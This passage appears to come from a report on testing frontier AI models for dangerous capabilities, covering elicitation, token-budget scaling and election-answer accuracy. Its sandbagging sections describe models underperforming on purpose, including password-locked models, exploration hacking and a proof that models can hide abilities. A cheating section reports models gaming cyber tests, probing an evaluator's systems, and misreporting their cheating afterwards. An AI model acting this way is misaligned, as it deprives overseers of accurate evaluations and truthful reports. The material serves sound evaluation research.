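GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from about 5% to 100%, as described earlier, when other researchers redid a set of Meta's cyber tests in 2024. Even the higher score didn't mean the model was dangerous. But Meta had treated its low results as ruling out dangerous capabilities, and those results couldn't support that conclusion.

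The estimate that elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would dates from 2023, and it may not hold for current models. *Frontier Lag* reports that in METR's 2024 tests, changes in elicitation made much more difference on some agent tasks than changing the model version did. The newer evidence is mixed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found large gains for weak models and smaller ones for strong models, and in OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss, several extra techniques raised scores by less than four percentage points. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools, so the baseline already includes some of what testers once had to add. Larger token budgets can still raise scores a lot, so testing a new model with a bare prompt is still not enough.

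### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Few published studies include as many of these steps as OpenAI's August 2025 study. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI had filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. The researchers assumed an attacker who could afford to retrain the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

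For biology, the team trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and let it use a web browser. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's own collections, and laboratory protocols in which the model o3 had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for testing.

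They compared the result with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that rarely refuses, as a proxy for what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it. The three Chinese models had no extra training. The table shows how the biology-trained gpt-oss compared.

| Biology test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
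|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments with unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The retrained model scored higher than the human experts on the written answers but still scored lower than them on ProtocolQA, despite the extra practice at finding errors. On four more biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

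The cyber training had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge, which may be practical only where failed attempts go unnoticed.

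Many of the cyber failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon. Some of these count as spurious under METR's guidelines, so the cyber result is weaker evidence of a missing ability than it first appears, although further training didn't fix these problems. The result is also out of date, since by June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could get partway through AISI's 32-step network attack.

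OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so their study understates what attackers could already do with those models and probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 already beat experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The researchers also warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

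METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The protocols with planted errors followed from one of these recommendations. METR considered five of its six urgent requests met, all except the one for clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders therefore don't know what score would have stopped the release, though they can see how hard the company tried to find the most the model could do. The review was also limited, since OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and had to approve METR's published account.

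### Whether to train every model for the worst

Steven Adler, who led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare, wants all leading AI companies to do this kind of training. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argues that companies underestimate the risk when they test only general-purpose versions, because a version trained for a task such as bioweapon design would show how much someone could get the model to do. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and Adler couldn't tell from its public reports whether it ran them. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss study, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the seven companies it examined had reported training a model for a dangerous task, although Anthropic and OpenAI had reported testing versions without refusals.

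One objection is the resources required. Even OpenAI's researchers lacked the capacity to retrain every comparison model. Experts also have to assemble the training data, and a company would need to repeat the work for each danger and each major release. Adler suggests less demanding improvements for companies that can't or won't do all of this. A commenter on the article points out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. Testing them would require no extra training.

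The other objection is that the test creates a dangerous model, which someone could steal or misuse. OpenAI kept its retrained versions private and described the training only in outline. The objection is fairly weak for an open-weight model, since others can do the same training after the release. It is stronger for a closed model, because attackers couldn't otherwise get a retrained version without first stealing the original. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful models already pose risks while companies develop and use them internally. This is a reason to learn about dangerous abilities early, but also to avoid creating another dangerous model without good security.

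The case for task-specific training is strongest for open-weight models and closed models that customers can fine-tune. For other models, a company could start with a small amount of training on harmless tasks that use the same skills. This might reveal abilities the model already has but isn't showing, though it would not establish the worst a rich attacker could achieve.

### Models that underperform on purpose

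To study sandbagging, researchers plant hidden abilities in models. A password-locked model, for example, answers well only when the prompt contains a certain password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can check whether elicitation brings it out without the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

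*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, made the hidden abilities harder to find. Besides password-locked models, the researchers built "circuit-broken" ones, in which further training also changes the model's internal processing when the password is missing. They tried prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, and the researchers recommended it.

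Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, show that a different kind of steering can work. At a given layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers average this state over honest answers and over sandbagged ones, and find the direction from one average to the other, *v*, scaled to length one. They then replace the state's value along that direction with *t*, its typical value in honest answers:

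**new h = h − (h·v)v + tv**

In one small model, the locked state had a value of −28 along this direction and the unlocked state +68. The ability returned only when the value passed about +31, so a small increase, or setting the value to zero, did little. Across eleven password-locked models, the method closed 94–101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. It closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap on three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, and failed on circuit-broken models.

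It also needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly, which evaluators may not have. A follow-up from November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, points out that anyone who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. The follow-up gets its honest examples by writing the opening of the model's answer for it, which partly restores the hidden ability.

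Detecting sandbagging has proved harder than removing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One group prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. A second group had 160 working hours to find those two without retraining any of the models. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, while training against refusals or on examples from other tasks didn't help. But the single-example training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

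Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. If a model fails every attempt in the same way, no attempt scores better than the rest and the training has nothing to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding successful actions on biology and AI research tasks. Supervised training on harmless examples quickly restored the abilities. This limitation matters for studies like OpenAI's, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning, though nothing suggests that gpt-oss avoided successful actions.

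A check that takes less effort comes from psychologists who test for faked memory loss. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to do badly. The check missed them because they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

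In all these experiments, researchers had trained or told the models to underperform. However, Jang and colleagues found that some frontier models reason about underperforming when they have enough information about their training, though the models were better at reasoning about it than at doing it.

### What can support a claim that an ability is absent

If a model can hide an ability, a failed test may never settle whether the ability exists. Mahran (2026) proves this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Someone with full colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind, but a colour-blind person can't pretend to tell red from green if the tester keeps checking. Similarly, a model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make can answer as if it made fewer. If it imitates a weaker model exactly, no test of its behaviour can tell the two apart. Behaviour can therefore show that a model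 has at least a certain ability, but showing that it has no more requires the model's cooperation.

The proof rests on the strong assumptions that the model knows how its evaluator sees things and can work out every reply the disguise requires. A sharper evaluator could detect an imperfect imitation. Mahran also treats a fine-tuned model as a different model, so the proof doesn't rule out learning about the original model by retraining it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, both disguises held up against questioning but failed after one training example.

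Mahran's argument is sound as a limit on certainty, but a decision about releasing a model needs only a well-supported probability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If their procedure would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, a failure to find it lowers the chance to about 4%. If the procedure would reveal it only two times in ten, the chance is still about 26%. Evaluators can roughly estimate the real detection rate by trying their procedure on models with planted abilities, as METR suggested in 2024. That estimate may be too high, since planted abilities may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for reasons of its own, as Taylor and colleagues warn.

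Evaluators testing for misuse only need to draw more capability out of a model than attackers will. They can fall short if the model underperforms only when it recognises a test, or if an attacker finds a technique they missed. METR recommends having a second team try to beat the first team's result. It also recommends a safety margin, so that evaluators claim a model lacks an ability only if it falls well short of showing it.

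Knowing what a model was trained on helps less than one might expect in estimating the most it can do. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology. With refusals trained out of both, they did about equally well on biology tests. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A developer who relies on such a filter therefore still has to test a fine-tuned version of the model.

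A defensible claim that a model lacks an ability might read, "In November 2026, two teams failed to get this model to complete the task after training it on 50 correct examples, and the same procedure had recovered nine out of ten planted abilities." Readers can use the date to decide when to ask for a new test.

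## Measuring how results change with effort

Such a claim should also state a budget, because the result may depend heavily on it. Evaluators can show how much the budget matters by measuring the score at several budgets and publishing the whole curve.

In a survey of ways to score ability, METR (2026) writes the score as a function s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time used. An ordinary test result is one point on this function, such as s(10 million tokens) = 30%. If the curve is flat at that point, the single figure is enough. If it is still rising, 30% is only a lower bound, and a comparison made at 10 million tokens may come out differently at 100 million. METR thinks that on most tasks today, an AI agent does better than a person when x is small for both, but the person overtakes it as x grows.

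Unequal budgets can distort comparisons between agents and people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce machine learning papers. People with PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The difference in time may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours. joelbkr expects models from April 2026 to make much better use of the extra time.

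McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the expensive end of the curve indicates what well-funded attackers could achieve, and the cheap end indicates what people with few resources could. A curve can therefore show part of the difference between worst-case and everyday conditions, but only the part due to spending, because safeguards and defenders stay as they were in the test.

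### AISI's budget studies

Until late 2025, measuring how results change with effort seemed to have little point. Models often lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a bigger budget usually did little to improve results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was changing. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result). Both gave the models a way to condense their earlier work, because a long attempt doesn't fit in a model's context window.

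Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, so most of the expense of such a study comes from running many tasks many times. The samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't determine how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

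A second study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on longer attacks in two cyber ranges. One is the 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI calls The Last Ones, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in relative terms (ten steps would become about sixteen), with no sign of levelling off. Getting this improvement takes more money but no extra skill from the person running the model.

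Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. The best run completed 22 steps, which the researchers equated to about 6 of the 14 hours they estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to 20 hours. On the industrial system, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

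In June, McFadyen and colleagues extended the work beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five without. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the usual range to the study's much larger one.

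| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
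| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets evaluators already use for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers used only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems per model.

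HealthBench is the real exception, because giving the models about 600 times the usual budget barely improved their results. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. A medical answer gives no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and say the models may lack the knowledge, the AI grader may be unable to recognise further improvement, or the software may not suit the task.

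When models could submit several answers on HealthBench and researchers counted the best one, the share of attempts with a good answer rose by 14 points, mostly within three submissions. But the models often went on to replace a good answer with a worse one. Ordinary users might not see this gain, because a patient who asked three times would have no grader to pick the best reply.

The cyber results in the same paper come from AISI's earlier tests. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high one.

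In other studies, extra effort stopped helping sooner. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models by training them. On the hardest test, a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents had spent the tokens refining their initial strategy when the task called for a different one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that performance leveled off in longer runs, across ten leading models. Persistence may help more on hacking puzzles than on most other tasks, and it would be a mistake to assume the same rate of improvement for biology or persuasion.

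### Longer tasks need larger budgets

A budget that is generous for a short task can make a long one impossible. To measure this, AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. The relation was roughly a power law:

**tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0**

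Under the formula, if one task takes a person twice as long as another, the successful run that uses the fewest tokens needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That rises much faster than the formula, which gives a 40-hour task at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack, fits the formula better, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Both the formula and the rule of thumb are good only for rough planning, because individual tasks vary a lot and AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming.

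The token budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, a popular measure of what models can do. AISI's version is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

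AISI still uses the lower limit when it tracks progress over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) explains that the limit makes models from different years comparable, and that without it the newest models solve too many tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for drawing a trend, but it would be misleading to report the two-hour figure as the most that current AI can do.

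### Working through one curve

Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones is a good example because AISI has published its average at two token budgets. At 10 million tokens, it averaged 9.8 steps. For 100 million, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a rounded average of 16 steps over ten runs. The figure used below, 15.6, is inferred from the largest gain in the cyber-range paper, 59%, which would raise 9.8 to 15.6 and is consistent with the rounded 16. The paper's abstract doesn't say which model made that gain, but using 16 instead would change little.

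A tenfold increase in tokens therefore added 15.6 − 9.8 = 5.8 steps. If each doubling adds the same amount, the gain per doubling is 5.8 × log₁₀2, or about 1.7 steps, and the whole curve is:

**average steps = 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)**

At a billion tokens, the formula gives 21.4 steps. AISI paid roughly $85 per 100 million tokens, so if cost rises in proportion, that run would cost about $850. To average all 32 steps, the model would need about 67 billion tokens, which would cost about $57,000. A rich attacker could pay that, but hiring a person for 20 hours would probably be cheaper.

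The extrapolation could easily be wrong. It rests on two averages, and a straight line fits any two points. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model may advance steadily and then reach one that it can't complete, however much effort it spends. Over a very long run, it may lose important details each time it condenses its notes, or persist with a bad plan, as the agents in the training study did. The curve must eventually flatten because there are only 32 steps.

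In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep improving with a larger token budget. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Extrapolating from the newer version's results at smaller budgets would have overestimated its later progress.

The formula could also be too pessimistic. If one difficult step is holding the model back, a better tool or a hint might get it past that step and several easier ones after it. The measured curve may also be inaccurate, because evaluators usually take the score at 10 million tokens from a run that continues to 100 million. A person who has a day for a job works differently from one who has a week, and METR notes that an agent might too if it knows its budget. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

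### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also spend a budget on several separate attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p in one attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model with a 3% chance per attempt has a 26% chance over ten attempts and a 95% chance over a hundred.

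The formula applies to a single task, but people often misuse it by putting in an average success rate across many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts across ten tasks. If it has a 30% chance on each task, ten attempts per task should solve about 97% of the tasks. But if it always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven, more attempts won't raise the total above 30%. Evaluators avoid this problem by directly measuring the results of repeated attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines the usual statistic, pass@k, as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

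Whether to make one long attempt or several short ones depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using the same total number of tokens. Models solved 61% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam with ten short attempts, against 42% with one long attempt. On FrontierMath the difference was under three percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse with short attempts, presumably because none of the ten was long enough for a hard problem. Multi-step attack simulations are probably more like FrontierMath, but the comparison did not include them.

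Extra attempts also help less when the user can't recognise a success. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, resubmitting raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with 9 points without that information. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* likewise found that models often produced a right answer in one of several attempts and then failed to choose it. An attacker usually knows at once whether a stolen password works, but somebody following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to find out that a step was wrong, so pass@k overstates how much a model would help that person.

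### What a few attempts can show

Long attempts cost money, so evaluators often make only about ten, and luck then has a large effect on the result. The April version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate could be well above or below 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare.

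The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, with an interval of about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that this comparison alone can't establish an improvement. If both versions were equally good, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 37% of the time. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

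A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts may still have a true success rate well below 100%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 74% to 100%, because a model with a true rate of 74% would still succeed on all 12 about one time in forty.

With no successes at all, evaluators mostly want to know how high the true rate could be. They can find the highest rate that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

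**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

A report that a model "failed all ten attempts" is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and thirty failures are compatible with a rate of up to 10%. The same formula gave the figure of 299 amateurs in the accounting-firm example.

These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the attempts are independent and that the test is a fair sample of what readers care about. Ten more runs on The Last Ones would narrow the interval for that network but would not help evaluators predict results on a different one.

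### Successes that shouldn't count

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat, unprompted, in some of its cyber tests. An AI monitor read the record of each attempt and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Models searched for published solutions, probed the test software for the answer, or attacked computers that weren't the target. Cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training has a large influence on them. The monitor may have missed cases, so the rates it found are lower bounds.

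In one test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a workaround, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models often failed to mention it or described it as allowed, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for its published results, and as far as it knows, none of those results include a successful cheat. It says such checks may become less effective as models improve.

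Cheating affects a score only if it works, and successful cheating seems to be much rarer than attempts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at CAISI for successes that came from cheating. Their figures are all lower bounds: 0.3% of records on one set of hacking challenges, 0.1% to 0.2% for each kind of cheating on a programming benchmark, and 4.8% on an internal test of exploiting known software flaws. The last figure is higher because models crashed the target server by flooding it instead of using the flaw.

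Small rates like these can grow when evaluators count the best of several attempts. If every attempt had a 4.8% chance of a false success, ten attempts would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. Larger budgets may add to the problem by giving a model more time to find a shortcut.

How evaluators score cheating can decide the result of a test on long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

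Evaluators usually count a cheat as a failure. This is reasonable, but it can make a model look weaker than it is, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been blocked. When the test is for a dangerous ability, the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the test again. Evaluators also need to look at what the cheat involved. A model that floods a server hasn't shown that it can exploit a subtle flaw, but the server's owner would still want to know that it can flood the server.

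### Falling prices

Many more people may soon be able to afford what only a wealthy attacker can afford today. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

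At that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 in computing now would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. But Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. The cost would take around 22 months to fall from $10,000 to $100 at the average rate, and three years at the slower one.

If the 13-fold fall applied to cyberattacks, $85 would buy as much a year from now as about $1,100 buys today on the Opus 4.6 curve. By the formula above, the result for $85 would rise from 15.6 steps to around 22. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps only two months after the release of Opus 4.6, using the same number of tokens, though its tokens may well have cost more. New models tend to raise the curve as well as reduce the cost of moving along it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved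 mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

Nobody has shown that the cost of attacks is falling at the same rate as the cost of answering exam questions. Estimates vary even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.2-fold on another. Comments under Roodman and Bye's article suggest that AI companies may be selling below cost, in which case part of the fall is a subsidy that could end. They add that the price of an answer excludes retries, checking and human supervision, which may not be getting cheaper nearly as fast.

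Cheaper computing also does not weaken a model's safeguards or a target's defences. When the target is undefended and the model is open-weight, however, money may account for most of the difference between the worst case and an ordinary one, so a report on such a test should include the likely cost of the same attack in a year or two.

### When to stop spending

Irregular suggests that evaluators look at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and when it is very large, because much of the money is spent continuing attempts that went wrong long ago. It is lowest somewhere in between, as in this invented example.

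| Budget per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| 10 million tokens | $10 | 20% | $50 |
| 50 million tokens | $50 | 40% | $125 |

A criminal with many possible targets would choose 10 million tokens. Even against a single target, five attempts at that budget cost the same $50 as one long attempt, and if they are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. The long attempt makes sense if the first failure would alert the defenders, or if the task can't be done in 10 million tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what ordinary attackers will do, but an evaluator who tests no higher may miss the worst case.

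For the worst case, it is more useful to check whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

**slope = [s(B) − s(B/2)] ÷ log₁₀2**

The slope is the number of percentage points that the next tenfold increase in effort would add if the trend continued. The evaluators treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau. A rise from 39% to 41% over the last doubling gives a slope of 6.6, so they should keep increasing the effort. This check can fail on a single long task, where the score may stay at zero until the model succeeds. For such a task, the time a person would need gives a rough minimum for how much effort to test. If an attack would take a person 20 hours, a flat score at 5 million tokens is very little evidence of a plateau.

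Evaluators also have to divide their budget between longer attempts and more attempts. In 2026 the AI Security Institute released a free tool, optstop, that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Whatever tool they use, evaluators should fix the stopping rule before they see any results. If a team checks after every attempt and stops as soon as it likes the result, its 95% intervals will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

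Evaluators can first write down the most that the attacker described in the claim would spend, allowing for how far prices will fall before the next planned test. They then start at or above the budget suggested by human working time on the task, and keep doubling it. They stop when the model has done what the claim describes often enough to settle it, when the slope falls below a limit chosen in advance and the transcripts show no fixable fault, or when they reach the attacker's budget. Their report should state which of these ended the test. If they reached the attacker's budget while the curve was still rising, they can conclude that the attack was out of reach at that price on that date, but not that the model can't do it.

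## Estimating harm in ordinary use

Almost anyone can afford an attack that costs $85 in computing, but a government can't tell from the price how many people will try it or how often they will succeed. Estimating this requires evidence about the released product and its users. Evaluators can ask the product ordinary questions, run controlled trials with volunteers, or study records of real attacks. These methods tend to miss very rare events, so researchers have also begun to forecast those from small samples.

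### Tests of the released product

The most direct approach is to ask a product the questions its users ask and check the answers. Several groups did this with chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Wrong answers about voting can do harm without any attacker, since someone who believes a wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word into seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one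 in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

The result of such a test can also depend on how the testers reach the model. A developer interface lets other software send questions straight to a model. On its own website, a company may add instructions, filters and sources to the same model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one such addition, which brings registration deadlines and voting locations from the organisation Democracy Works into ChatGPT. A test through the developer interface could easily miss it. In a 2024 article in the Las Vegas Sun, a group that had tested five models through developer interfaces warned that the answers don't always match those from the models' web versions.

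Testers can check whether the developer interface affects a chatbot's error rate by putting some of the same questions to the web version, but a small sample can miss a real difference. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers 33% of the time through the developer interface, and safeguards on the web version lower that to 25%. Testers would need about 500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a few dozen web answers, they could establish that the web version also makes errors, but they couldn't rule out that it makes fewer.

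Other tests of the same kind produced quite different error rates. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study of four chatbots by Forum AI.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
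|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Answer on voting logistics could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | Answer on voting logistics had a wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | Answer was wrong or outdated | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | Answer was wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government | Answer about elections had at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

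Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions and the definition of failure, so the table can't show whether chatbots improved between May and October. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn against treating their results as typical of the country. They asked each question only once, with no follow-up, and used developer interfaces for five of the six models. The share of complete and accurate answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, so an average over English speakers would miss the worse answers Spanish speakers get.

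Companies also test their own products, but they may measure something easier. Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the midterms and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 95% of the time. Searching is sensible but doesn't guarantee a good answer. In the June test, where web search was also on, only 64% of the same model's English answers were accurate and complete.

To estimate harm from an error rate, evaluators need to know how many people ask and what they do with the answer. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. In less prominent contests, such as judicial races, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. A test limited to questions about deadlines and polling places would miss any harm from that advice.

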